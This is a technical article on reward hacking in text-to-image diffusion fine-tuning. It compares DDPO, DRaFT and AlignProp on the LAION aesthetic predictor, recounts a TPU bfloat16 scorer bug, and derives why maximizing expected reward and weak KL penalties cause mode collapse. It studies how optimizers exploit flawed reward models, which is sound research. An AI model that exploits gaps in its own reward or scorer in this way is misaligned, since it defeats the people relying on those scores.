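Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small score differences when pictures score alike, which matters for reward hacking. Early in a run, the wolf pictures' scores might have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so a picture 0.3 points above their average gets A = 1. If the wolves later look so alike that the standard deviation falls to 0.03, a lead of 0.03 points also gets A = 1. People would probably be almost evenly split between two such pictures, but training would reinforce the higher-scoring one as strongly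 as it earlier reinforced a clear improvement. With the raw score, this push would weaken as the differences between pictures shrank. This arithmetic doesn't show how much normalization adds to the hacking in practice.

### From animals to artwork

The aesthetic experiment started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used prompts of the form "a wolf", with the animal taken from the list of 45. For the wolf, the aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 reward queries, or about 78 rounds. This is a large change, because scores above 6.5 are much rarer among LAION's web images than scores around 6.

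The score kept rising in longer runs. Clark and colleagues report a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries, based on corrected results they obtained directly from DDPO's developers. That is above the median for Édouard Cortès, the painter of city scenes whose work scored highly on WikiArt, and shows how far the run had moved from the pictures the predictor normally rates. The predictor's moderate correlation with human ratings on ordinary images is therefore little reason to trust such a high score.

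As the score rose, natural-looking images of animals gave way to stylized artwork. A separate test supports the idea that the predictor itself gives higher scores to this look. Clark and colleagues searched for a prompt that would raise the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion's images without changing the model's weights. The best they found asked for "a stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting and "golden hour light".

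This may seem odd, since the predictor was trained mostly on photographs. One possible reason is that SAC's single ratings of AI art vary more widely than AVA's averaged ratings of photographs, so SAC could have influenced the fitted weights more than its share of the images would suggest.

The change of style isn't reward hacking in itself, because the prompt "a wolf" doesn't specify a medium and a painting satisfies it as well as a photograph does. The change is an improvement only if people prefer the paintings, which the aesthetic score cannot establish. The short prompts also limit what the experiment could show about prompt fidelity, since they include no setting or second object for the model to leave out. Black and colleagues found that the style carried over to animals and everyday objects outside the training list.

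### Checkpoints picked by hand

Black and colleagues write on DDPO's project page that, on all their objectives, the model "eventually destroys any meaningful image content to maximize reward." They chose not to study this overoptimization in the paper. To show what DDPO could do, they looked through the checkpoints and picked the last one before the images noticeably deteriorated.

This is a reasonable choice for a paper about a new algorithm, and they disclosed it. But it means the pictures show the result of DDPO combined with a person who stops the run at the right moment.

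The chosen pictures also don't show when the decline began, so a reader cannot tell whether the model had another 20,000 useful queries ahead of it or only a few hundred, or how much of the later rise in score came with worse images. The score curve continues past the point where the pictures are representative, so readers can easily assume that the good images and the high scores came from the same checkpoint. And because the researchers judged by eye when to stop, other teams cannot apply their rule consistently to a different model or use it to compare two algorithms.

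There is little evidence about what happens to the aesthetic model after that point. The project page shows content being destroyed under two rewards, one for small JPEG files and one for large ones, and neither depends on human taste. The blog post makes the same claim about "all the tasks", but its aesthetic results came from the faulty scorer. Those results are good evidence that DDPO can ruin pictures while raising their score, but much weaker evidence that the real LAION predictor leads to pictures without meaningful content, rather than attractive pictures that all look alike.

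In the blog post, Black and colleagues added that no general-purpose method for preventing overoptimization existed at the time, and they called it an important problem for future work.

### The scorer that was wrong

On July 12, 2023, GitHub user seashell123 (2023) asked in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* why a rerun of the published experiment didn't match the paper. The rerun used a new PyTorch version of the code on a single graphics processor. It generated the 256 images of each round one at a time and updated the weights twice per round. It produced none of the paper's "stylized line drawings", and its reward started at 5.5, above the 5.1 at which the paper's curve ended.

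Kevin Black, the paper's first author, told seashell123 in a reply that he had already noticed the same discrepancy. He had given identical images to the old JAX scorer and the PyTorch scorer and got completely different scores. The layers that turn an embedding into a score were working correctly, and the difference came from the CLIP image encoder before them. For the image he tested, the two embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.8, where identical embeddings would give 1.

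The wrong scores came from the hardware, although Black first suspected the frameworks. The original experiments ran on TPUs, which by default multiply in a number format called bfloat16, even when the program supplies more precise 32-bit numbers. When he ran the JAX code on a CPU or GPU, its embeddings matched PyTorch's. The PyTorch model also gave scores similar to the wrong ones when he switched it to bfloat16.

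The bfloat16 format stores each number in 16 bits, seven of which hold the digits after the first. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so 1.003 becomes 1. A single rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. Neural networks usually work well despite errors of this size, which is why TPUs can use the format by default. In CLIP's encoder, however, the errors evidently grew as each layer worked on the rounded results of the one before.

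Black's tests are strong evidence that bfloat16 arithmetic was responsible, but they don't show which operation inside CLIP was so sensitive to it. He tried to recreate the line drawings by training with the bfloat16 version of the PyTorch scorer, but failed. He attributed this to small remaining differences, since a TPU multiplies in bfloat16 but adds up the products in 32 bits.

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The invented two-number predictor from the previous section shows how much a rotation of that size can change a score. Its weights were 2 and 1 and its bias was 5, so an image at (0.6, 0.8) scored 7.0 and one at (0.8, −0.6) scored 6.0. If a fault rotates the first image's embedding by 37 degrees, to (0, 1), its score falls to 0 + 1 + 5 = 6.0, the same as the second image's, even though the pictures and the weights haven't changed.

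Black finally compared both versions of the scorer on images from the LAION dataset, and found that the TPU version gave the ugliest meme and the most beautiful painting similar scores. He called the paper's aesthetic results "totally wrong".

The main text of the blog post presents the line drawings as showing what kind of image the LAION predictor rates as more aesthetic, but a footnote acknowledges that the score model was not exactly correct. The drawings therefore show only what the faulty version rated highly. The working predictor would probably have given them modest scores, as it did most of WikiArt's illustrations.

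Because the paper changed after this discovery, figures for DDPO's aesthetic run from different sources are not always comparable.

| Result | Scorer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Line drawings, with a final score of about 5.1 | Faulty | First version of the paper, May 2023 |
| Starting score of about 5.5 | Correct | PyTorch rerun, July 2023 |
| Wolf, from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 queries | Correct | Revised paper |
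| 7.4 after 50,000 queries | Correct | New run supplied to Clark and colleagues |

The wolf's score starts at 5.95, which does not fit a curve whose average ends at 5.1, so the wolf scores must come from the corrected experiment. Black and colleagues published the final paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

### Why the curve rose anyway

The faulty scorer was useless for distinguishing good pictures from bad ones, yet DDPO trained on it without difficulty. DDPO requires only that scores differ between images the generator can make, and do so consistently enough for DDPO to learn from them. The faulty scorer met that requirement, as does JPEG file size.

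The linear form of the predictor makes this easier to see. Suppose the fault had turned every embedding e in the same way, which can be written as multiplying it by a rotation matrix R. The faulty score would then be

w · (Re) + b = (Rᵀw) · e + b,

which is a perfectly regular linear predictor with the wrong weights. Training would push images toward the direction Rᵀw instead of w, and the reward would climb just as smoothly. The actual rounding errors were surely less tidy than a single rotation, but the example shows how a scorer can lose its connection to human taste and still be easy to optimize.

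A rising reward curve therefore shows that the optimizer is raising the score it receives, but not whether that score is right. In the blog post, Black and colleagues compare DDPO with reward-weighted regression on three rewards, including the faulty aesthetic score, and DDPO does best on all three. Despite the fault, this is still a fair test of which algorithm raises a given score more effectively, because both algorithms worked with the same score.

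Looking at the pictures didn't expose the problem either, because the line drawings were striking and fitted the expectation that training on an aesthetic score should produce something artistic. Black still thought them far more eye-catching than the correct results. If the fault had produced grey blurs, someone would presumably have investigated sooner.

In hindsight, the level of the curve was a better clue than its direction. The model had supposedly learned to maximize the score, but it ended at 5.1, barely above the minimum for the images used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. Scoring a few dozen plainly attractive and plainly ugly images before training would have exposed the fault within minutes. Black ran a test of this kind when he compared memes and paintings, but only after he had found the cause.

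The corrected code had another fault, this time in the training. When several processors share the work, each computes gradients from its own images, and the program has to combine them before it changes the weights. Black had posted reference curves for the PyTorch version in July 2023. In September, in the thread that seashell123 had started, another user asked why the aesthetic curve had changed. Black answered that he had fixed the gradient synchronization and rerun the experiment, and that it did seem to perform better.

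## How does DRaFT raise the score faster, and where does it end?

DRaFT calculates how each trainable weight affects the aesthetic score, whereas DDPO infers this from thousands of scored pictures. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT is more than 200 times faster. On the same animal prompts, DRaFT's images improve at first, then become nearly identical high-scoring pictures. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. It reached even higher scores, but they had to stop training on the aesthetic score early to keep the pictures faithful to the prompt.

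### Following the score back to the weights

In their conference slides, Clark and colleagues call it their key observation that the sampling chain is differentiable. This means that a tiny change in a weight produces a tiny, calculable change in the finished picture. At each step their sampler, DDIM, estimates the finished picture and then moves part of the way toward it:

x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t

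x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂₀ + σ_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

The last step gives x₀, the compressed picture, which the decoder turns into pixels p. CLIP turns the pixels into an embedding e, and the predictor turns the embedding into a score r. The chain rule links the score to the trainable weights θ:

∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂e · ∂e/∂p · ∂p/∂x₀ · ∂x₀/∂θ

Backpropagation computes this product from left to right. The predictor, CLIP, the decoder and the original generator all stay fixed, and only the small LoRA matrices change. One training step on the aesthetic score looks like this:

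1. Draw four animal prompts and fresh starting noise for each.
2. Run all 50 denoising steps and decode the results.
3. Score the four pictures and backpropagate the scores to the LoRA weights.
4. Move those weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

(The pseudocode in the paper subtracts the gradient at the last step, which would lower the score. This must be a misprint.)

The first factor is simple for the LAION predictor. The score is w · e + b, so its gradient with respect to the embedding e is the weight list w for every image. Scaling the embedding to length 1 removes the part of w that would only lengthen it and leaves w − (w · e)e. In the earlier two-number example, with weights (2, 1) and an image at (0.6, 0.8), this is (0.8, −0.6), which turns the embedding toward w. The gradient becomes zero only when the embedding already points along w.

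The one-number example from the account of DDPO shows why DRaFT needs fewer samples to estimate the gradient. Suppose the reward is four times the number x, and the model draws x from a bell curve with a centre of 0 and a spread of 1. DDPO's push on the centre is the reward times x, or 4x², so a sample at 0.5 gives a push of 1 and a sample at 2 gives 16. The average over many samples is 4, but an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by about 0.6. DRaFT differentiates the reward and gets 4 from a single sample.

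DRaFT only works if the reward has a usable gradient. JPEG file size does not, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and rewarded pictures that changed little when compressed. The LAION predictor has a usable gradient, so DRaFT can use it directly.

Memory is the other obstacle, since backpropagation normally needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion would need about a terabyte of memory for one picture. Training only LoRA weights halves that. Gradient checkpointing saves a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, which brings the total down to 15 gigabytes and lets it fit on one graphics processor.

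### Why the last step is enough

Clark and colleagues found that they could skip most of the backpropagation. Their variant DRaFT-K generates the picture in the usual 50 steps but backpropagates through only the last K. DRaFT-50 is the full method, and DRaFT-1 backpropagates through only the final step.

The truncated gradient took less compute than the full gradient and worked better, even though it ignores the effect of the weights on all the earlier sampling steps. The averages below come from models that Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, a preference reward model, for 10,000 steps.

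| Model | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |

The aesthetic score showed much the same pattern, with results getting worse as K rose above 10.

The likely reason is that gradients explode. A weight's influence at step t reaches the finished picture only through all the later steps, so the gradient contains a product of their effects:

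∂x₀/∂θ = Σ_{t=1}^{K} J₁ J₂ … J_{t−1} · (direct effect of θ on x_{t−1})

Here J_s describes how a small change in x_s alters x_{s−1}. If each step magnified a change by, say, 10%, the change would grow 2.6-fold over 10 steps and 117-fold over 50. The earliest steps would then dominate the sum, and small differences in the starting noise could change the sum greatly.

Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew with K in this way. Beyond K = 30, the gradients were also nearly at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone. Results with gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size, support the explanation. A tight limit helped DRaFT-50 substantially, while DRaFT-1 performed almost the same with limits from 0.001 to 1,000. But DRaFT-50 still performed worse than DRaFT-1 with clipping, so the size of the gradients cannot be the only problem.

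DRaFT-1 takes its gradient only from the last sampling step, but it can change the whole picture because the same LoRA weights operate at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched the weights on only for the last few steps, the pictures barely changed. The weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to have a substantial effect, and using them early in sampling mattered too.

Another variant, DRaFT-LV (for "low variance"), computes several gradients from each picture. It adds a little noise to the finished picture, removes it with one denoising step, scores the result and backpropagates through that step. It does this n times with different noise and adds up the gradients, so their random parts partly cancel. With n = 2, DRaFT-LV was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1. It needed only about 10% more computation, because generating the picture takes 50 passes through the network.

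### From better animals to one picture

For the aesthetic experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 45 animal prompts from the DDPO paper. They used LoRA matrices of rank 8 and four pictures per update. A full run of 2,000 updates generates 8,000 pictures and takes about an hour and a half on four TPUs.

The TPU fault that corrupted the scorer in the original DDPO experiment probably did not affect the DRaFT experiment. Clark and colleagues knew of the fault and cite the thread in which seashell123 raised it. Their model also scored 5.4 before fine-tuning, close to the starting score of 5.5 in the PyTorch rerun of DDPO and above the final score of 5.1 in the faulty run.

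The pictures first got better, in the judgment of Clark and colleagues, and then collapsed into very similar ones with high scores. Their example pictures score 5.4 before fine-tuning and 7 at the point labelled "collapsed". The researchers call this reward hacking because the model has lost its variety.

The collapse is hard to dispute, because pictures of different animals visibly look nearly the same. The earlier improvement is less certain, because Clark and colleagues neither asked people to rate the pictures from this run nor reported a measure of variety for each checkpoint. The experiment therefore shows only that the pictures were best at a score somewhere between 5.4 and 7.

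Training also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the LoRA weights toward zero. With zero LoRA weights, the generator is identical to the original model, so weight decay pulls it back toward its starting point. At the strength used here, this pull was evidently too weak to prevent the collapse.

### How many pictures each method needs

DDPO needed 50,000 reward queries to reach a score of 7.4. If DRaFT is more than 200 times faster and the comparison counts scored pictures, DRaFT would need fewer than 250 to reach the same score. The other ratios that Clark and colleagues give then allow rough estimates for related methods, including ReFL, an earlier method by the developers of ImageReward. ReFL stops at a random late denoising step, predicts the finished picture directly from there, and backpropagates the score of that prediction.

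| Method | Pictures needed for 7.4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 50,000 | Reported by its developers |
| DRaFT-LV | Fewer than 250 | At least 200 times faster than DDPO |
| DRaFT-1 | Roughly 500 or fewer | About half as efficient as DRaFT-LV |
| ReFL | Roughly 500 or fewer | About half as fast as DRaFT-LV |

These estimates assume that the 200-fold figure refers to DRaFT-LV, the fastest variant. DRaFT-50 needs more pictures than DRaFT-1, but the paper gives no ratio. The count may also understate how often DRaFT-LV uses the predictor. With n = 2, it scores each picture and two re-noised copies, so if the comparison counts only the original pictures, DRaFT-LV uses the predictor three times for each picture counted.

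Even so, by this estimate DRaFT-LV would reach a score of 7.4 before DDPO had finished scoring its first round of 256 pictures. At four pictures per update, DRaFT-LV would need about 62 updates, or roughly three minutes of the 90-minute run.

DRaFT's speed makes it harder to stop training in time. A 50,000-query DDPO run offers about 195 rounds from which to pick a checkpoint by eye, as Black and colleagues did. Someone using DRaFT would have to save and inspect pictures every few updates to have a similar choice, and nearly all of a run of the planned length would come after training had stopped being useful.

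The speed-up is also less impressive because it is measured at a target score of 7.4. DRaFT's example pictures had already collapsed at 7, so comparing how fast methods reach 7.4 probably measures how fast they reach pictures people don't want. It would be more useful to compare how many queries each method needs to produce the pictures people like best, but neither paper collected the ratings needed to do that.

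### AlignProp reaches 8.9

AlignProp, a method by Prabhudesai and colleagues, also backpropagates the reward through the sampler into LoRA weights. Their paper appeared within weeks of DRaFT and cites it. The main difference is that AlignProp randomly chooses how many sampling steps to backpropagate through for each update, from 0 to 50.

They chose to vary K after trying backpropagation through the full chain. In that trial, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs (rounds of training). They do not name the reward they used, so the trial is evidence about full backpropagation rather than about the aesthetic predictor. A fixed small K avoided the identical images, but they argue that it favours the short-term effects of the weights over their effects on earlier steps. Varying K reduces that bias.

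AlignProp's results with HPSv2 support a larger K, contrary to those of Clark and colleagues. AlignProp scored 3.30 with random K, 3.14 with K = 10 and 2.91 with K = 1. (These appear to be ordinary HPSv2 scores multiplied by ten.) Clark and colleagues got the equivalent of 3.47 using the last step alone (K = 1), which is higher than AlignProp's best score. The two teams used different learning rates, prompts and lengths of training, and neither tested which of these differences explains the disagreement.

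For the aesthetic score, Prabhudesai and colleagues used animal names as prompts, following DDPO, and held back some animals for testing. The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5. These are the average scores after 100 epochs:

| Model | Training animals | New animals |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 6.21 | 6.04 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 |

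The DDPO figure is close to the 7.4 that DDPO's developers gave Clark and colleagues, which makes both figures more credible. AlignProp's 8.94 is far above even the median score for Édouard Cortès's paintings, so the predictor's agreement with human ratings on ordinary pictures is even less reason to trust that score.

Prabhudesai and colleagues present the high scores as a success and describe AlignProp's pictures as much more artistic than DDPO's. In the appendix, however, they explain that the aesthetic reward doesn't depend on the text and was trained on a relatively small dataset, so pushing it above a certain score can make pictures match their prompts less well. To avoid this, they stopped training at the seventh epoch.

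The table reports scores after 100 epochs, so the 8.94 presumably comes from a model trained far past epoch 7, when its developers thought it wise to stop. For another experiment, which blends the weights of two fine-tuned models, the paper lists an aesthetic model with a score of 7.13. This may be the one they stopped early. If so, they judged a score of about 7 to be near the limit, which is also where Clark and colleagues found their pictures collapsed.

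In the paper's human ratings, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk preferred AlignProp's image quality to the base model's in 79.2% of comparisons and to DDPO's in 82.4%, but the AlignProp and DDPO models had been trained on HPSv2. Nobody compared the aesthetic model's images, at either epoch, with the base model's, so the ratings don't show which people prefer.

Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that AlignProp was 25 times more efficient than DDPO in both data and training time, a smaller advantage than DRaFT's. With HPSv2 as the reward, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four processors. The two speed-ups are not comparable, because the ratio depends on the reward, the target score and the DDPO implementation. Both teams found that using gradients greatly reduces training. For reward hacking, the exact factor matters less than how few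 updates there are in which to catch the hacking. In the comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues, ReFL already showed overoptimization after 14 updates.

### The same deer under three rewards

To test whether the collapse depends on the reward, Clark and colleagues trained separate DRaFT models on the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2, with the same 45 animals. They made two versions of each, one for photographs and one for paintings, because the reward models behave differently for the two. They then generated "a photo of a deer" and "a painting of a deer" with each model, starting from the same random seed.

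The deer looked quite different. HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photorealistic pictures. Clark and colleagues show the results for the aesthetic score and PickScore but don't describe them.

The base model, animals and starting noise were the same, so the reward must account for most of the difference. This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model's look comes from its reward and isn't simply what Stable Diffusion produces when trained hard on any reward. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from the same large version of CLIP, so the difference between the looks they produce comes from how their developers trained them afterwards, most plausibly from whose votes they used and what they asked those people to compare. The LAION predictor uses a smaller CLIP model and different human ratings, and either could explain its distinct look.

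HPSv2 and PickScore seem to overlap only partly. DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when it trained on HPSv2 itself, but by only 0.018, less than a quarter as much, when it trained on PickScore. Clark and colleagues describe this as transferring fairly well, which is reasonable for two models built on separate sets of votes. But most of the gain from training on HPSv2 was specific to HPSv2, and the test does not measure how much of that part people would value.

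The learned styles carried over to subjects other than animals. A model trained on HPSv2 with animal paintings applied the same style to a tree, a city skyline, a spaceship and an old man. This generalization is useful to someone who wants that style, but it also means that a preference learned from 45 short prompts can affect everything the model generates.

### Hacking as a test of the reward

Clark and colleagues think that reward hacking like this collapse exposes deficiencies in existing rewards, and that fixing a reward requires first finding where it departs from what people want. A faster optimizer finds those gaps sooner, so methods like DRaFT could help researchers build better rewards.

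Another DRaFT experiment asked the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and rewarded it when ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled the result a cat. The generator kept each animal's shape but gave it cat-like texture. The hacked pictures showed that the classifier relies heavily on texture, without anyone having to guess this flaw in advance. Other researchers had already found the same weakness by different means.

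The aesthetic collapse is less informative. It shows that the highest-scoring pictures lack variety, but the predictor scores one picture at a time and cannot reward variety across a set. It is disputed whether the predictor or the training objective is at fault. Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety by applying heavy dropout to the predictor and by adding a reward for dissimilar pictures, but neither gave satisfactory results.

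DRaFT's speed also doesn't help unless someone recognizes the failure. Training DDPO with a faulty scorer produced line drawings that people admired, and DRaFT would only have produced whatever images that scorer favoured in less time. DRaFT works as a test when researchers know what the pictures should look like or have people rate them, because they can then see where the score disagrees with that standard.

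A reward that fails under DRaFT can still be adequate for uses that optimize it less strongly. In AlignProp's comparison, DDPO ended near 7 and AlignProp near 9 on the same predictor. A flaw that appears only above 8 would not have affected the DDPO run, and it matters even less for sorting existing photographs.

Researchers could have people rate the collapsed images and add those ratings to the training data, which would lower the predictor's score for that look. But this may not prevent another collapse, because a retrained predictor of the same linear form would again have one highest-scoring direction in CLIP's space, and a fast optimizer could move toward it within minutes.

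## Why do the images converge on one look?

Training for the highest average score doesn't reward variety, so with enough training a model settles on whatever look the aesthetic predictor scores highest. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so it pulls pictures of wolves and pictures of ants toward the same look. A KL penalty preserves variety only if it is strong compared with the score differences between styles. Reward models that take the prompt as input give each prompt its own target, but training on them has also narrowed the images' style.

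### One target for every prompt

The aesthetic score equals b + ‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between an image's CLIP embedding e and the predictor's weight list w. Let ŵ be the same list scaled to length 1. The cosine of the angle between two lists of length 1 is 1 minus half their squared distance, so

score = b + ‖w‖ − (‖w‖/2) · ‖e − ŵ‖².

The only part of the score that differs from image to image is the distance between the image's CLIP embedding, e, and a fixed reference point, ŵ. Training on the aesthetic score is therefore equivalent to rewarding closeness to ŵ in CLIP's embedding space, whatever the prompt. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that when all embeddings have the same length, a reward for closeness to a reference point is also a linear reward. The application to the LAION predictor comes from algebra,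 not from an experiment.

By the same algebra, a shared target makes unrelated images alike. Suppose the embeddings of a wolf picture and an ant picture both have cosine c with ŵ, and the parts of them perpendicular to ŵ are also perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two embeddings is then c². If training raised c from 0.3 to 0.6, their similarity would rise from 0.09 to 0.36, and at c = 0.9 it would be 0.81. These values are invented, but they show that two images can converge in CLIP's space even though training never compares them.

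This doesn't explain why the pictures become nearly identical. An embedding has 768 numbers, so it can still vary in 766 directions once its length and its angle to w are fixed. Many different pictures also share almost the same embedding, because CLIP reduces the 786,432 colour values in a 512-by-512 image from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 768 numbers.

Karczewski and colleagues pulled generated images toward a reference photograph in two ways. Samples rewarded for closeness in pixels turned into the reference image, while those rewarded for closeness in CLIP's embedding space stayed diverse but had similar content. A shared target there can therefore explain a shared style or subject, but the loss of variety in poses, backgrounds and compositions needs another explanation.

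### The objective gives no credit for variety

Suppose a model can make three pictures, scoring 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2. Its average score is 7.1 if it makes each equally often and 7.2 if it makes only the highest-scoring one. Training maximizes the average score, so it favors making only that picture, even though people may find a model that makes all three far more useful.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that this holds for any reward. They look for the distribution p(x) over images that maximizes the average of r(x), and use a multiplier μ to enforce the rule that probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize is

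∫ p(x) [r(x) − μ] dx + μ.

μ must be at least the highest reward, because if r(x) exceeded μ for some image, adding probability there would raise the total without limit. Wherever r(x) is below μ, any probability lowers the total, so p(x) must be zero. All the probability therefore ends up on the image with the highest reward.

If several images tie for the maximum, any mixture of them is optimal. Jena and colleagues assume that the reward is not flat at its peak, so no large region of images shares the top score. This is reasonable for exact scores, because tiny changes to a picture usually alter its embedding slightly. But many pictures have almost the same embedding and therefore almost the same score, so the aesthetic score is probably close to flat in many directions. The proof still gives a single best image, but its score may be only minutely higher than those of other images.

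For a model conditioned on prompts, the proof gives one best image per prompt. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so its best image is the same for every prompt. That fits DRaFT's collapsed run, in which pictures of different animals looked nearly the same. PickScore does depend on the prompt, so its best image can differ between prompts. Jena and colleagues trained SDXL on PickScore and made six images from "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic". The images still showed the subject, but they had lost the variation in pose and background that the base model produced from the same seeds.

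### Is the reward or the objective to blame?

Jena and colleagues argue that the collapse is an unavoidable result of maximizing expected reward, because their proof assumes nothing about the reward model or the training algorithm. They reject Clark and colleagues' view that the collapse shows the reward is deficient.

They use the same argument to explain why dropout in the aesthetic predictor, even at a rate of 95%, didn't prevent the collapse. With dropout, the model maximizes the score averaged over all the random versions of the predictor, and that average is still a fixed reward with its own best image.

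Averaging the LAION predictor's score over random dropout gives essentially the same reward. The predictor's layers only multiply and add, so its overall list of weights still points in the same direction after averaging, provided dropout isn't also applied inside CLIP. Dropout makes each gradient noisier but doesn't change what training optimizes for, so the experiment's failure is unsurprising.

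The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of "reward hacking". Jena and colleagues use the term for a model that produces only a very small subset of images, and they prove that this can happen without a faulty proxy.

Clark and colleagues are right that the reward leaves out something people want, but improving a score for single images couldn't supply it. Their other remedy, an added reward for dissimilar images, compared images within a batch. Giving this term a large weight made the batches more varied, but the aesthetic score fell and some images became overly stylized. Jena and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because the total reward is no longer an average of separate image scores.

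*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which aims to make generated images more varied, includes a small test on an artificial distribution with several known clusters. A reward for one cluster moved the probability onto that cluster, while an objective that rewarded coverage of every target cluster spread the probability among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, and argues that the usual explanations, too little exploration or too weak a penalty, are incomplete.

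The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution and is trained until it can't improve any further, so it doesn't show how soon variety disappears. Real runs stop earlier, and LoRA restricts what the model can learn. Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse with LoRA. This suggests that the restriction offers little protection, though this is based on their runs and doesn't follow from the proof.

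The training objective causes the outputs to narrow, and the reward determines which look they converge on. Replacing the LAION predictor with a better one could therefore still leave the model producing a single look, though a more attractive one.

### What a KL penalty does to the mix

A KL penalty changes the objective, so the best distribution is no longer a single image. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let p₀ be the base model's distribution, s(x) the score and β the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one image to another gains nothing, which requires

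s(x) − β [log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1] + λ = 0

for every image, with the same constant λ. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(s(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of the base distribution. Every image that the base model could make remains possible, but the high scorers gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose 90% of a base model's animal pictures are photographs that score 5.5, and 10% are paintings that score 6.5. These figures are invented, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

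| Penalty strength β | Paintings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 5.60 |
| 1 | 23% | 5.73 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5.95 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 6.44 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 6.50 |

At β = 0.2, the one-point lead multiplies the odds of a painting by exp(5), or about 148. The odds were 1 to 9 in the base model, so they become about 16 to 1. At β = 0.1, only about one picture in 2,450 is a photograph. The last step in the table adds 0.06 points to the average score but removes nearly all the remaining photographs.

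The penalty is weak here because it has an upper limit. A model that makes only paintings, in the base model's usual variety, has abandoned nine-tenths of its former output, but its KL divergence from the base model is only log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points, while the average score rises by 0.9.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies language models, proves a general version of this result. If the gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the penalized optimum puts a probability arbitrarily close to 1 on the best strategy. In the example above, the probability of a painting exceeds 99% once β falls below about 0.15.

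### Large differences vanish first

The formula also gives the ratio between any two images, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*:

p(x)/p(y) = p₀(x)/p₀(y) · exp((s(x) − s(y))/β).

Two images with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had in the base model. A score difference of 4.6β multiplies that ratio by 100 in favor of the higher-scoring image. At β = 0.1, this takes only 0.46 points, so a style that trails by a full point disappears, while two paintings 0.05 points apart stay almost as evenly matched as before. At β = 0.01, the better painting would be about 150 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was in the base model.

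This suggests that if the medium makes the largest difference to the score, it should become uniform first, followed by finer points of style and then composition. Published runs loosely fit this order. DDPO's pictures became stylized artwork, and DRaFT's faster training ended in nearly identical images. Nobody tracked medium, palette and composition separately in those runs, so the order remains a prediction from the formula.

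DDPO has no KL penalty, but the formula may still describe it partway through training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealized learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. In the simplest model of this kind, each image's probability grows at a rate equal to its score minus the current average. After training for a time t, the distribution is proportional to

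p₀(x) · exp(t · s(x)),

which is the penalized optimum with β = 1/t. In this idealized case, training longer without a penalty is the same as weakening the penalty. It would also explain why the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments acted like stopping early.

Real networks probably collapse faster than the formula implies. The formula adjusts every image separately, but a generator uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that makes one wolf picture more likely also changes pictures of other animals. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a related problem in models that generate a sequence piece by piece. If the model cannot represent the ideal tilted distribution and β is small, even a slight advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the base model, so training tends toward a narrower distribution than the ideal one. The paper presents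 this as a qualitative prediction, and its argument does not directly cover diffusion models.

The β values in the table don't show which settings work in practice. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION score with several penalty weights. A weak penalty of β = 0.1 led to overoptimization, as the formula would suggest. But the aesthetic score still rose significantly at β = 10, a setting that would increase the paintings' share in the example above only from 10% to 10.9%. The training code may have rescaled the reward, or the model may not have converged to the formula's optimum. Jena and colleagues found that the best setting also depends on the generator. With PickScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at a penalty weight of 0.1 and broke down at 10, while SDXL made high-quality images at 10.

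### Do the predictor's tastes foretell the look?

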